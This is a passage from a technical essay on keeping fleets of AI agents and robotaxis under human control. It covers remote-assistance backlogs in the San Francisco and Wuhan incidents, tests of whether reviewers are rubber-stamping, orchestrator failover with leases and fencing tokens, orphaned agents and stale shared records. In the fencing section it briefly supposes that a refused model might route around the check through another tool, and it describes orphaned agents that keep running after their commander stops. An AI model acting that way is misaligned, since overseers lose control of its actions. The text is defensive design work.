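An early version of California's Senate Bill 1246 required one remote worker for every three cars, and the California Legislature's analysis describes a change to one for every five. For 3,000 cars, that would mean 1,000 or 600 people on duty instead of 70. Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* objected that such a ratio ignores how often cars ask for help per hour, trip or mile. That criticism is fair for ordinary days, but a company that staffed for its ordinary rate of requests would have too few workers when a shared fault made that rate jump.

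### The San Francisco blackout

Robotaxis escalate to people in much the same way as the shop's language-model agents, though they aren't that kind of agent themselves. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. The outage began at 1:09 p.m. and peaked two hours later at about 130,000 customers, according to Smart Cities Dive.

A Waymo car treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but it sometimes asks a remote assistant to confirm that it may go and waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company introduced these checks early on as a precaution, and that they had worked in smaller outages. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday.

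The cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. Waymo (2026) told the state regulator that at about 5 p.m. requests for confirmation rose far above their usual number and answers slowed. Some cars stood still at dark intersections. The connection normally takes a quarter of a second or less each way, so the delay came from waiting for a person to become free.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In over 96% of these stops, the car later drove on by itself. Staff or first responders had to move the rest, which numbered at least 63 according to the county's transportation authority (SFCTA). Waymo points out that the 1,593 include stops with other causes, such as traffic jams, so the figure overstates the effect of the queue.

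Some of the cars also blocked one another. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, noted that clearing such a jam may require freeing particular cars first. A car that gets its answer still can't move if the car in front is waiting for one. If the system treats every car as independent, an assistant may spend time on a car that is stuck anyway. Smith also speculated that poor sorting and assignment of requests had made the delays worse than a staff shortage alone would have.

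Accounts of the cause differ, but a backlog of requests is better supported than a lost connection. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reports that the cars lost contact with their base when the 5G network failed. Waymo's filing mentions no such loss, and a backlog can form only if requests get through. Some cars may have lost their connection as well. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, called the event an "operational management failure" in Fortune (2025) and did not think the cars' own software had failed.

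The same surge overwhelmed the telephone line that Waymo keeps for emergency services. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 31 calls that the city's emergency dispatchers made to the line between about 3 and 8 p.m. The calls took two hours and 36 minutes in total, mostly on hold, and one dispatcher stayed on the line for 53 minutes. An ambulance arrived 40 minutes late because a stopped Waymo car was in its way. Another car blocked a fire engine on its way to a burning building, and a dispatcher was still on hold about it 21 minutes after the city first told robotaxi companies to avoid the area.

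Mayor Daniel Lurie bypassed the queue by texting Waymo's chief executive. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) describes five text messages in three hours, the first about that fire engine. He had also had to intervene in June 2025, when dispatchers called the line five times without getting an effective response until he sent a text.

Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m., nearly an hour after the surge began. It ordered the cars to pull over and park, then called them back to the depots in waves so that they would not add to the congestion. The city counted 42 incidents with driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. The largest number of reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after the suspension. At 8:24 p.m. the chief executive told the mayor that all the reported locations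 were clear. Service resumed the next day, except where the power was still out.

By the end of January, Waymo had added a way for staff to mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and cuts the number of confirmations they ask for. It had also added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dead traffic lights, so the company can react sooner.

New rules came more slowly. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) requires companies to answer first responders within 30 seconds and to direct their cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an order. Engadget's *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* reports that the signed version of Senate Bill 1246 requires companies to tell local authorities where their cars are during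 a system-wide failure, starting in July 2028. The city had also asked the state's Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) to require emergency plans that scale with fleet size, but CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), proposed in September, deals with permits, exemptions and airports instead.

A second jam followed on 4 July 2026, when more than 100,000 people came to San Francisco for the fireworks. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) quotes a letter in which the mayor blamed much of the disruption on Waymo cars and wrote that manual overrides reportedly had not worked as designed. Some cars ran out of power in the traffic, and crews had to tow them. Marking a blackout would not have helped, because this time the cars were all affected by a crowd.

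### Shortening the queue

The table shows the effect of several responses to the shop's one-hour surge. The pause stops the agents behind the extra requests, so demand returns to 30 an hour.

| Response | Largest backlog | Longest wait | Time from start of fault until queue is empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 2 hours | 5 hours |
| Three more people after 30 minutes | 90 | 45 minutes | 2 hours |
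| Pause after 20 minutes | 40 | 40 minutes | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| Nine people on duty all day | 0 | none | no queue |

Nine people would be busy for only a sixth of their time on ordinary days, so a reserve that can join within half an hour is much cheaper. It still needs training and practice, and it must not depend on whatever has failed. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Missy Cummings, whose work on drones appears above, calls for federal rules that require backup remote operations. Some of Waymo's facilities lost power in the blackout. Half of its remote assistants work abroad, which Markey's office criticises as a safety and security risk, but a local power cut can't affect them all.

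Pausing agents is the most cost-effective response in the shop, where its main drawback is delayed work. It depends on noticing the surge early, since every minute at 180 requests an hour adds two to the backlog. Low-priority agents, such as those that look for idle servers, should stop first, while agents that keep the checkout running continue. Pausing is riskier for machines on a road, because a robotaxi that stops in a traffic lane becomes an obstacle.

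Sorting requests by risk doesn't reduce the total work, but it gets urgent cases handled sooner and delays the rest only slightly. If one request in ten is urgent, the surge produces 18 urgent requests an hour, which one person can handle. The last routine request would wait about two hours and six minutes instead of two hours. It is harder to decide what counts as urgent. If each agent rates its own requests, an agent that is confidently wrong may put a dangerous shutdown at the back of the queue. A fixed rule based on the action, such as putting anything that deletes data first, avoids this but ignores circumstances. Waymo told the city's hearing that it had since created its own triage system.

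Merging requests saves far more when they share a cause. In the surge, 150 of the 180 requests come from the failed monitoring tool, so one decision could settle them all, but a mistake in it would also apply to all 150. Suppose ten of the servers differ from the rest in a way that matters. If the reviewers check ten requests at random before answering the whole group, they miss all ten exceptions about half the time. Checking 30 takes the three reviewers half an hour, and they still miss all ten about one time in ten. A merged answer should therefore be one that does little harm if it is wrong, such as "leave these servers running".

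The fleet can also prevent these questions, as Waymo does when it marks a blackout. In the shop, it would notify every worker that the monitoring tool is unreliable and tell them to stop using its lists and leave the servers alone. A false notice would also reach every agent at once, and Yu and colleagues found that errors in shared input did far more damage than errors given to one agent. The notice should name its source and expire unless someone renews it. Someone has to recognise the shared condition before sending a notice, so an alert on the number of requests is useful even when nobody yet knows the cause.

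### Reviewers who stop looking

People can also shorten a queue by checking less carefully. If the shop's three reviewers spend 90 seconds on each request instead of three minutes, they clear 120 an hour, which cuts the largest backlog to 60 requests and the longest wait to half an hour. This would look like an improvement on a chart of waiting times, even if the reviewers had started rubber-stamping, or approving requests without examining them.

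In medicine, a 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of software warnings about dangerous prescriptions. Many of the warnings were irrelevant, so overriding them was often correct, but a person who is right to dismiss nearly every warning learns to dismiss the next one whether or not it matters.

Rare errors are also harder to see. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner reported in 2005 that people searching pictures for a target missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. As the shop's agents improve, their reviewers' task becomes more like the second search.

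Workers have less reason to ask a hurried reviewer, who may be less accurate. The shop's threshold for acting alone was 65% with a helper who is right 90% of the time. If the reviewers' accuracy falls to 70%, the threshold falls to 45%, and the wait lowers it further because each question delays the work more. Acting alone on something irreversible is still unsafe, so a worker with that kind of question should fall back on a safe default until a reviewer has time.

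Machines can act on wrong answers from people. Markey's office cites an investigation by the US National Transportation Safety Board, which found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. The account gives no sign that the assistant was tired or rushed, but it weakens the companies' assurance that their cars ignore dangerous advice.

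Airports check whether screeners are still paying attention by inserting images of weapons into the X-ray pictures of real bags, then telling the screener afterwards that it was a test. The shop's harness could test its reviewers the same way, by inserting requests that a careful reviewer would refuse, such as shutting down a server with live connections, and blocking the action whatever the reviewer decides.

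Suppose the reviewers refused 14 of 20 planted requests, a catch rate of 70%. If they also refused 21 bad requests from real agents in the same period, there were probably about 30 in total, and about nine got through. The estimate is rough because, with only 20 tests, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 88%. It also assumes that planted requests are as hard to spot as real bad ones. They are probably easier, because they contain only errors that their writers could think of.

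Planting one test for every 20 real requests adds 5% to the reviewers' work. The shop would still do better to keep the tests running during a surge, when reviewers are most likely to rubber-stamp requests, and to pause its low-priority agents as soon as the share of tests that reviewers catch drops.

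## What happens when the commanding agent fails or loses contact

When the people on call pause the shop's low-priority agents, their order goes through the orchestrator. If the orchestrator has crashed, neither that order nor the leads' questions get through. Another agent then has to take command, and the twelve agents below need to know what to do until it does. Distributed systems engineers worked out most of the method for replacing a commander decades ago. Fleets of agents need some changes to it, mainly because an agent can take minutes to finish a single step.

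### Silence from above

A lead can observe only that orders and replies have stopped. To notice this sooner, engineers use a heartbeat, a small message that a program sends at fixed intervals to show that it is running. If the shop's orchestrator sends one every ten seconds, and the leads treat the orchestrator as lost after 30 seconds without one, they notice a crash within 20 to 30 seconds. If the network loses one heartbeat in a hundred at random, three in a row go missing and cause a false alarm about once every four months. Real losses come in clusters, so false alarms will be more frequent.

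The meaning of an agent's heartbeat depends on which part sends it. If the harness sends it, the signal continues even when the model is looping without making progress. If it is sent only between model calls, a long call looks like a crash. Suppose the orchestrator makes 200 calls a day and one in a hundred takes longer than five minutes. A five-minute limit would remove a working orchestrator from command about twice a day, while a 20-minute limit could leave the fleet without a commander for 20 minutes after a real crash. The fleet can use both signals, with a short limit for the harness's heartbeat and a long one for the time since the orchestrator last completed a step.

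No time limit removes the uncertainty. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in 1985 that if messages can take arbitrarily long, no deterministic procedure can guarantee that a group of computers will reach agreement when even one of them may crash. The lead faces the same difficulty, since a slow computer and a dead one look the same from outside. Practical systems therefore sometimes replace a commander that was only slow, and their designers try to make that mistake harmless.

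### Electing a successor

The database lead may lose its link to the orchestrator while the other two leads still receive orders. If it then took command on its own judgement, the shop would have two orchestrators, so the decision to take command needs a majority.

Suppose the shop records who is in command on five replicas, which are copies of one small conventional program (not an agent) on five machines. When a standby orchestrator stops receiving heartbeats, it opens a new term, a numbered period of command, and asks the replicas for their votes. Each replica gives at most one vote per term and saves it to disk so that it cannot vote twice in the same term, even after a restart. The standby wins with three of the five votes. Raft, a widely used protocol that Ongaro and Ousterhout published in 2014, works this way.

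Now a network fault separates three of the replicas from the other two. A standby on the side with three can win, while one on the side with two can collect only two votes and has to wait. Any two majorities of the five replicas share at least one replica, which can vote only once per term, so a term can never have two winners.

A fleet of *n* replicas needs more than *n*/2 votes to elect a commander. A fleet of five can therefore lose two members and still elect one. A fleet of six can also lose only two, because it needs four votes, so the sixth replica doesn't let it survive more failures. If a fault splits a fleet of five into groups of two, two and one, no group has the three votes it needs, and the fleet has no commander until a link returns.

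Language-model agents should not cast these votes themselves, because the guarantee depends on each voter remembering that it has voted, and an agent can lose that fact from its context. An election also replaces only an orchestrator that has gone silent, not one that is running but sending work to the wrong workers, which is the kind of fault that Zhu and colleagues studied.

### Two commanders at once

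The majority rule prevents two orchestrators from winning the same term, but the old orchestrator won an earlier term. If it is on the side with two replicas, it may still be running and giving orders because it cannot receive the message that it has been replaced. Engineers call this condition split brain.

In October 2018, GitHub, which hosts software projects, lost a link to its main data centre on the US East Coast for 43 seconds, according to its published account. Its failover software, Orchestrator, reached a majority vote without that data centre and moved the main databases to the West Coast. The East Coast databases had already accepted changes that never reached the West, 954 of them in one busy cluster, and the West Coast databases then began accepting new changes. Because each coast now held records the other lacked, GitHub could not switch back without losing data, and its service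 was degraded for 24 hours and 11 minutes. The vote had worked as designed, but a time limit longer than 43 seconds would have avoided the handover. A longer limit would also have delayed the handover after a real failure.

A lease, which is a grant of authority that ends at a set time unless the holder renews it, reduces this danger. Suppose the shop's orchestrator holds command for 60 seconds at a time and asks a majority of the replicas for a renewal every 20 seconds. When the fault leaves it in contact with only two replicas, it cannot renew, so its harness has to stop sending orders once the 60 seconds are over. The successor waits for the old lease to run out before it gives its first order. The clocks must run at nearly the same speed, though they need not show the same time. If their speeds differ by 1%, their timings of a 60-second lease differ by 0.6 seconds, so the successor should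 wait an extra second.

A lease fails if its holder doesn't notice that it has expired. A program can check its lease, find two seconds left, and then freeze because its machine has stalled. If the lease expires before the program resumes, it will still write. The gap between checking and acting is much wider for an agent, because an orchestrator decides from what it read before a model call, and the call may outlast the lease. The harness should check the lease again after the call, immediately before it acts. That reduces the gap to the time a message takes to arrive, but messages can be delayed too.

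### The old orchestrator returns

To close the remaining gap, the system that receives a write has to check it. Each time command changes hands, the replicas issue a number, called a fencing token, that is one higher than the last. The commander attaches its token to everything it writes. The record store stores the highest token it has received and rejects any write with a lower one.

Suppose the shop's orchestrator has a simple harness that waits for the model's reply before doing anything else. The harness doesn't renew the lease during a call or check it afterwards.

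| Time | Event | Highest number in the record store |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00:00 | The orchestrator takes command with number 7 and writes its plan | 7 |
| 9:00:40 | It renews its lease and starts a long model call | 7 |
| 9:01:40 | Its lease runs out | 7 |
| 9:01:45 | The standby wins the election, receives number 8 and writes that it is in command | 8 |
| 9:05:10 | The old orchestrator's call ends, and it tries to mark server 12 as retired, with number 7 | 8 |

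The store compares 7 with 8 and rejects the entry. This check works regardless of why the old orchestrator was late or whether its clock was wrong.

If the successor had won the election but written nothing, the highest number in the store would still be 7, and the store would accept the late entry. A new commander should therefore write its number to the store before doing anything else, including reading the records it plans to rely on.

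The old orchestrator's harness should treat the refusal as proof that another agent has taken command, and end the run. If it passes the refusal to the model as an ordinary error, the model may try to get around it, for example by writing through another tool.

Fencing works only if the receiving system compares the numbers. The shop can build this check into its status board, but a payment company's refund service will probably ignore the numbers, so the shop would have to send refunds through its own small gateway that checks them. Workers can also refuse any order whose number is lower than the highest they have received. A worker cut off together with the old orchestrator would still obey it, having never received an 8, but the status board would refuse the worker's entries because they carry the 7 that came with the order.

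The number shows only which commander is current. If the new orchestrator marks a busy server as retired, the store accepts the entry.

### What the successor has to recover

The agent elected as the new orchestrator starts with an empty context. It needs the old plan and the reasons for it, a list of open tasks with the worker, permissions and deadline for each, and a record of the promises its predecessor made. For example, the old orchestrator may have told the billing lead that nobody would touch the payment servers until the nightly accounts were closed, or told a person on call that it would wait for her approval before removing any database. A successor that doesn't know about a promise may break it without any sign of a fault.

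The successor can recover most of the open tasks by asking the leads, but a promise the failed orchestrator made to a person on call may not be in any lead's context. In the Incident Command System, the outgoing commander briefs the incoming one and everyone learns of the change. An orchestrator cannot brief its successor after it crashes, so it has to keep a written briefing up to date as it works.

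The orchestrator usually records each order before sending it. For example, it writes "order worker 4 to add a server", sends the order, and records the result when it arrives. If it crashes in between, its successor finds an order without a result and has to check with the hosting service whether the server was added before sending the order again. In Raft, a replica refuses to vote for a candidate whose records are behind its own, so the winner has every entry that a majority has stored.

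The record should keep orders and promises word for word, because Rong He's measurements show that summaries lose findings. Losing one promise about the payment servers can do more harm than losing several search results.

A lead could take over as orchestrator, since it already has context on part of the job, but its three workers would then have no lead. A standby orchestrator avoids this and uses little compute, since it makes no model calls until it is needed.

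### Orphaned agents

An orphaned agent is one that keeps running after the agent that started it has stopped. Programs on Unix-like operating systems also continue by default when their parent process dies, and the system assigns them to a caretaker process. An orphaned database worker told to cut costs could go on shutting down servers after the job has been cancelled. If a replacement commanding agent starts twelve new agents while the twelve old ones are still running, two teams will be repairing the same servers. Reid and colleagues include replicating agent populations in their list of failures that can arise in multi-agent systems.

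One remedy is a stop signal that passes down every layer. An agent that receives the signal stops starting new agents, then passes the signal to each agent below it, waits for their confirmations, finishes or undoes its current step, and stops. If a lead passed the signal on first, it could then start another worker that would never receive it. The harness should keep the list of agents to stop, because the model may lose track of a worker it started hours earlier.

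The signal travels through the leads, so if a lead dies, its three workers can't receive it. To cover this case, each agent runs on a time-limited lease from the one above it, and its harness ends the run when the lease expires. If each layer grants a full 60 seconds, a lead can run for up to 60 seconds after the orchestrator dies, and a worker whose lease was granted at the last moment can run for another 60. If no agent may grant more time than remains on its own lease, all twelve agents stop within 60 seconds of the orchestrator's death.

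Agents with short lives may stop before a successor can take over. In the example above, the successor took command 65 seconds after the last renewal, by which time agents with 60-second lives would all have stopped. Five-minute lives would give the successor time to adopt the old leads and renew their leases, but real orphans would then run for up to five minutes.

The third remedy is to cap the number of agents. If every agent may start three others, five layers below the orchestrator contain 363 agents. A depth limit, like the one in Codex CLI, stops that growth but doesn't count orphans. A cap on the whole fleet includes them if the harness keeps the count outside any agent. With a cap of 15, a successor that finds twelve orphans running can start only two new agents, so it has to adopt or stop the orphans first. The cap also slows recovery when the orphans are hard to reach.

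### Safe defaults

Until a new commander arrives, each agent falls back on its safe default. "Stop" is the obvious choice, but stopping is harmless only for some tasks. The shop could give its agents these defaults:

| Agent | Default when contact is lost | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Worker looking for idle servers | Stop and change nothing | A delay only wastes a little electricity |
| Worker copying customer records | Finish the copy, then stop | Half a copy is useless, and another agent may mistake it for a whole one |
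| Billing worker restarting a payment server | Finish this restart and begin no others | A half-started server cannot take payments |
| Network worker moving traffic off overloaded servers | Continue within fixed limits for an hour, and page a person | Without it, the checkout may fail |

An agent must be able to carry out its default action using only what it can still reach. If a network worker has to read the status board before it moves traffic, and the same broken link cuts it off from both the board and the orchestrator, it cannot carry out its default.

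### The Wuhan stoppage

Robotaxis depend on such defaults when they lose contact with their operators. On the evening of 31 March 2026, many cars from Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese company Baidu, stopped on the roads of Wuhan.

*Apollo Go autonomous vehicles stall in Wuhan, causing traffic disruption* (Zhang, 2026) cites a traffic police statement that calls to the emergency line about motionless cars began at around 8:57 p.m. Police and transport officials worked at the scene with Apollo Go's staff. All the passengers got out safely, and nobody was injured. The police gave "system failure" as the preliminary cause and were still investigating.

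Reuters took the figure of at least 100 cars from a traffic officer in a video published by the news outlet The Paper. The officer said passengers could open the doors, but some hesitated to step out into heavy traffic and called the police. Local media reported that some passengers were trapped for nearly two hours. According to TechNode (2026), witnesses said cars had stopped in fast lanes and in the middle of elevated roads with their hazard lights flashing. Internet Info Agency (2026) reported that cars behind had run into some of the stopped ones, that the app still showed the trips as normal, and that customer service was unreachable for long periods.

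The loss of the cloud connection is a reported cause, not an official finding. According to EVMagz, Apollo Go customer service staff told local media that the problem was linked to network abnormalities, but Baidu had not yet given a cause. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary published 100 days later, states without naming a source that the cars lost communication with the cloud platform. According to the commentary, this triggered their "minimal risk strategy", the procedure for ending a trip when a car cannot continue safely, and they stopped where they were. It adds that the emergency button and the phone in the car brought no effective help.

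That explanation fits the simultaneous stops, but so would a faulty command or software error that reached many cars at once. Caixin Global (2026) put the Wuhan fleet at more than 1,000 cars as of late 2024, so the fault may have affected only part of the fleet, although nobody has published how many cars were on the road that night. The failure to reach customer service is weak evidence about the link, because a hundred simultaneous calls could have blocked the lines anyway. If the reports are right, the cause also differs from that of Waymo's stoppage in San Francisco, where the cars could still send their questions but had to wait for a person to answer.

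The consequences were larger than for most robotaxi incidents. Apollo Go suspended its Wuhan service, and 凤凰网 reported that most of the cars were still parked under covers on 9 July. China stopped issuing new licences for Level 4 cars, which drive themselves within set conditions with no human driver to fall back on. The halt also applied to Baidu's competitors, according to Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026). San Vicente (2026) reported in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents* that authorisations were in force again by 23 July.

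### The Chinese standard

China began work on its first mandatory safety standard for such cars in 2025, according to 经济参考报's *适用于L3级和L4级 自动驾驶系统安全要求国标发布* (2026), so Wuhan did not prompt it. According to 凤凰网, the approval draft completed on 16 June requires a car whose connection becomes unstable or whose remote assistance fails to reach a reasonable outcome using its on-board system, and does not allow it to leave the problem to remote staff. Internet Info Agency's *China Unveils First Mandatory National Standard for L3/L4 Autonomous Driving* (2026) likewise reports that a Level 4 system must manage risks itself, without relying on remote assistance for the driving.

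The government published the final standard on 30 July, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System*. Sun Hang, one of its drafters, told the news agency Xinhua that a Level 4 car ending a trip has to reach a safe area where it does not obstruct traffic and stop there (唐 (2026), in *自动驾驶有了安全准入基线 从这些方面读懂新国标*). The companies that helped draft the standard include a Baidu subsidiary (Global Times, *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety*).

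A car that halts in the fast lane of an elevated road clearly misses that target. The cause of the stoppage is unsettled, and whether the rule would have prevented it depends on that cause. A car that has lost only its link can still sense the road and could drive to the next exit. A car whose driving software has failed may be unable to move, in which case a duty to use local control does not help.

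Smith had raised a related point after Waymo's cars stopped in travel lanes in San Francisco. SAE J3016, the engineering standard that defines the levels of automation, calls the state in which a car should end up a "minimal risk condition". Smith has argued for four years that the term needs a minimum standard, so that a company cannot apply it to just any stop.

### One default for the whole fleet

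When a single car stops in a lane with its hazard lights on, other drivers can usually get around it. When a hundred cars stop on the same ring roads, they block traffic and the crews coming to clear them. Tech Brew (2026) blamed the dependence on central cloud systems and the lack of a clear plan for when many cars stop at once.

A default that passes every test on one car can still be dangerous for a fleet. Shanghai's rules for test and demonstration vehicles, in force since 30 October, require companies to send staff to an immobilised driverless car within 15 minutes, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026). A company with ten crews could easily do this for one car, but if a hundred cars stopped at once and each took a crew half an hour, including the drive, they would need five hours to deal with them all.

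The shop has the same problem. Suppose every worker has the default "if you cannot reach a server, restart it". When one server crashes, this repairs it. But if a network fault cuts the workers off from all the servers while the hosting service can still reach them, the workers restart every healthy server at once and turn a short loss of contact into an outage. The opposite default, "if the orchestrator is silent, stop", would halt every worker, including the network workers that keep the checkout running.

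The fleet cannot agree on a better plan once contact is lost, so differences in how agents respond have to be built in beforehand. Different roles can have different defaults, as in the table above. Agents with the same role can wait for a random time before they act. If 100 agents each choose a moment within ten minutes, they act on average once every six seconds, and the later ones can see whether the earlier actions made things worse. Raft also uses random waiting times, to keep several standbys from asking for votes at the same moment. A delay doesn't suit every default, since a car that cannot drive safely has to stop immediately.

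Agents can also check how widespread the fault is. A worker that cannot reach one server has probably found a broken server. But if it cannot reach any server, the fault is more likely in its own connection, so it should leave the servers alone.

### Authority granted in advance

A commander can also decide beforehand what subordinates may do if they lose contact. Aviation and the military have both done this, with very different amounts of authority:

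| Who has lost contact | Authority granted in advance | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot flying on instruments in the US | Continue on the assigned route and land, or land early in clear weather | The rules fix the route and altitude |
| Apollo Go car in Wuhan, according to press reports | Stop | None on where it stops |
| Level 4 car under China's new standard | Drive to a safe area and stop there | The area must be out of traffic |
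| British missile submarine | Carry out the prime minister's sealed letter | The commander must first establish that the government has been destroyed |

The pilot's rule works because controllers know it too, so they can predict the path of an aircraft whose pilot no longer answers and keep others out of its way. The Wuhan cars were predictable only in that they stood still, and the drivers behind them had no warning.

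The submarine's commander has by far the most authority and so needs the best evidence that contact is lost. The historian Peter Hennessy has reported that one of the commander's checks is whether the BBC's Radio 4 is still broadcasting, which is a channel separate from the military ones. The shop could use a second channel too. A lead that gets no messages from the orchestrator could query the five replicas to find out which agent is in command, and page a person on call, before it uses any special authority.

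Giving a worker more authority when the orchestrator goes silent is risky, because a slow model call, a broken cable or an attacker who blocks messages can also cause the silence. A worker should therefore not gain any permission from silence that would be dangerous in a false alarm. The shop could let a lead postpone work, keep existing services running and restart a server within the usual limits, but still forbid it to delete a database, however long the orchestrator has been gone.

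Like permissions, orders for what to do if contact is lost go out of date. Suppose the orchestrator tells the network lead to move all traffic to the backup servers if contact is lost, and an agent later retires those servers. If the link then fails, the lead will send every customer to retired servers. The orchestrator should give each such order an expiry time and replace it whenever the plan changes, and the lead should check that the backup servers respond before moving anyone to them.

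## Shared records, and what goes wrong when agents act on them

If an agent is ordered to use backup servers that another agent has since retired, the order fails because the agent is acting on an outdated record. Fleets accept this risk because the alternatives are slow. If the shop's 13 agents relied on direct messages, they would have to keep 78 pairs in step, and reports sent up through the leads would lose findings at each summary. With a status board, every agent reads and writes in one place. The board also outlasts the agents that write on it, so a replacement can pick up the work. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* lists shared state among five ways to organise agents and recommends it when they build on one another's findings.

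A record can mislead its readers because it is out of date, because one agent has overwritten another's entry, or because it was never true.

### Stale reads

A stale read occurs when an agent acts on a value that has changed since the agent read it. Permissions go out of date in the same way. Ordinary programs can make this mistake too, but they usually act within milliseconds of reading. An agent takes seconds or minutes to act, and the old value stays in its context until something makes it read the value again.

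*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recorded a stale read on a live cluster of servers. A faulty update had left three services running a bad image (the packaged program that a server runs). Agent A had to find and repair every affected service. Agent B had to prepare a trial copy of one of them, geo, with whatever image geo was using.

Agent A listed the services before the copy existed, so it planned three repairs. Agent B read geo's image 4.5 seconds into the run, while it was still bad, and built the copy from it at 6.1 seconds. Agent A made its repairs at 8.2 seconds. Both agents reported success, and the copy kept the bad image. No alarm went off, because the copy would receive no traffic until the next release. Agent A found the copy in its final check but judged it to be outside its task.

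If the two agents had worked one after the other, in either order, the copy would have ended up with the good image. Database engineers call a run serialisable when its outcome matches that of running the tasks one at a time in some order, so this run was not serialisable. The agents never wrote to the same service, and the fault came from what they read. Giving each agent its own records to write, as fleets often do to avoid conflicts, would not have prevented it.

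### The AWS outage of October 2025

Part of Amazon's cloud went down on 19 October 2025 because a program relied on a check that had gone out of date. The programs involved, described in AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), were conventional software, not AI models. Many other services depend on DynamoDB, a database service, and programs find it through address records in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory. A program called the Planner regularly writes a new plan of which machines should receive traffic. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, apply these plans to the address records. The copies run independently in separate groups of data centres so that the work continues if one fails.

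The failure took four steps:

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the plan in force and began to update the records one by one. It then ran into unusually long delays.
2. The Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them to all the records.
3. The slow Enactor reached the main record for the region and wrote its old plan over the new one. It had checked the plan's age only at the start.
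4. The second Enactor ran its clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied. The old plan was now in force, so deleting it left the region's record with no addresses at all.

After that, no Enactor could apply another plan, and engineers had to repair the records by hand. Programs could not open new connections to DynamoDB in the region from 11:48 p.m. until the addresses came back between 2:25 and 2:40 a.m.

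Writing the old plan was idempotent, but it still did damage because it came after a newer write. An action that is safe to repeat can therefore do harm if it is repeated late. A comparison at the moment of each write, as fencing tokens allow, would have rejected the old plan. The slow Enactor would also have avoided this by checking the plan's age again just before writing, unless a newer plan arrived between the check and the write.

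The outage continued after DynamoDB came back. The system that manages Amazon's rental computers keeps a lease on each physical server and needs DynamoDB to renew it. Many leases had lapsed during the night, and when the system tried to restore them all, the queue grew so long that leases timed out again before the work was done. Engineers had to slow incoming requests and restart some of the managing machines, and had restored every lease by 5:28 a.m. Other effects lasted until 2:20 p.m. AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the fault.

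Leases protect a fleet of agents when a lease holder disappears, but if every renewal needs the same store, a fault in that store can end all the leases at once.

### Limits on staleness

An agent could avoid most stale reads by fetching every record again before each step, but it would reread the same text many times. *Token Coherence* (Parakhin, 2026) calculates the number of tokens this would take for four agents that work for 40 steps with three documents of 4,096 tokens each. Sending every document to every agent at every step takes 4 × 40 × 3 × 4,096 tokens, or about 1.97 million, most of them for text that has not changed.

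Processor designers met a similar problem decades ago. Each core of a processor keeps its own copies of data from the main memory, and a copy becomes wrong when another core changes the original. Parakhin borrows their solution, a protocol called MESI after its four states. A central service records one state for each agent and document:

| State | Meaning | What the agent can do |
|---|---|---|
| Modified | The agent has changed its copy, and the stored version is out of date | Read and write |
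| Exclusive | Only this agent has a valid copy, which matches the stored version | Read and start writing |
| Shared | Several agents may have valid copies | Read, but ask before writing |
| Invalid | The agent's copy is no longer valid | Fetch the new version first |

Only one agent at a time may hold a document in the Modified state. Before writing, an agent asks the central service, which marks all other copies invalid. The other agents fetch the new version only when they next need it, so the amount of data transferred depends mainly on how often a document changes and much less on how many steps the agents take.

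With *n* agents, *S* steps and *W* writes to each document, the protocol saves at least 1 − (*n* + *W*)/*S* of the tokens. With four agents, 40 steps and two writes to each document, the saving is at least 85%. In Parakhin's simulation the saving was 95.0%, and with about 20 writes to each document it was still 84.2%.

These savings are relative to the most wasteful method, and the simulation contained no language models. Many agents already fetch files only when they need them, so they would save much less. For these agents, Parakhin found that marking copies invalid only after a write was complete, the method he otherwise recommends, used 20 times as many tokens as marking them invalid when the write began.

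The protocol also sets a staleness limit *K*, the number of steps an agent may rely on a copy without checking it. A limit of zero forces a check before every use and removes the saving. Parakhin reports that an automatic search of about 2,400 states found no breach of the limit, but the printed specification contains no rule that makes an agent stop and check. Under its definitions, an agent that reads a document five times in a row breaks a limit of three. A fleet that relied on the limit would therefore have to enforce it in the harness.

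Write permission expires after 30 seconds by default, and the service then discards the unfinished change and unlocks the document. Parakhin saw this undo valid work when the model took more than 20 seconds to reply.

A single staleness limit doesn't suit every use of a record. Suppose a server in the shop switches between idle and busy about once every 30 days, or 720 hours. An entry that was right when an agent wrote it then has a probability of about *t*/720 of being wrong after *t* hours. If we score the harm of a wrong shutdown at 200 and the burden of a fresh check at 0.1 on the same scale, checking is worthwhile once (*t*/720) × 200 exceeds 0.1, which happens after about 22 minutes. For a weekly report, where the harm of a wrong entry scores 1, the limit is three days.

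### Lost updates

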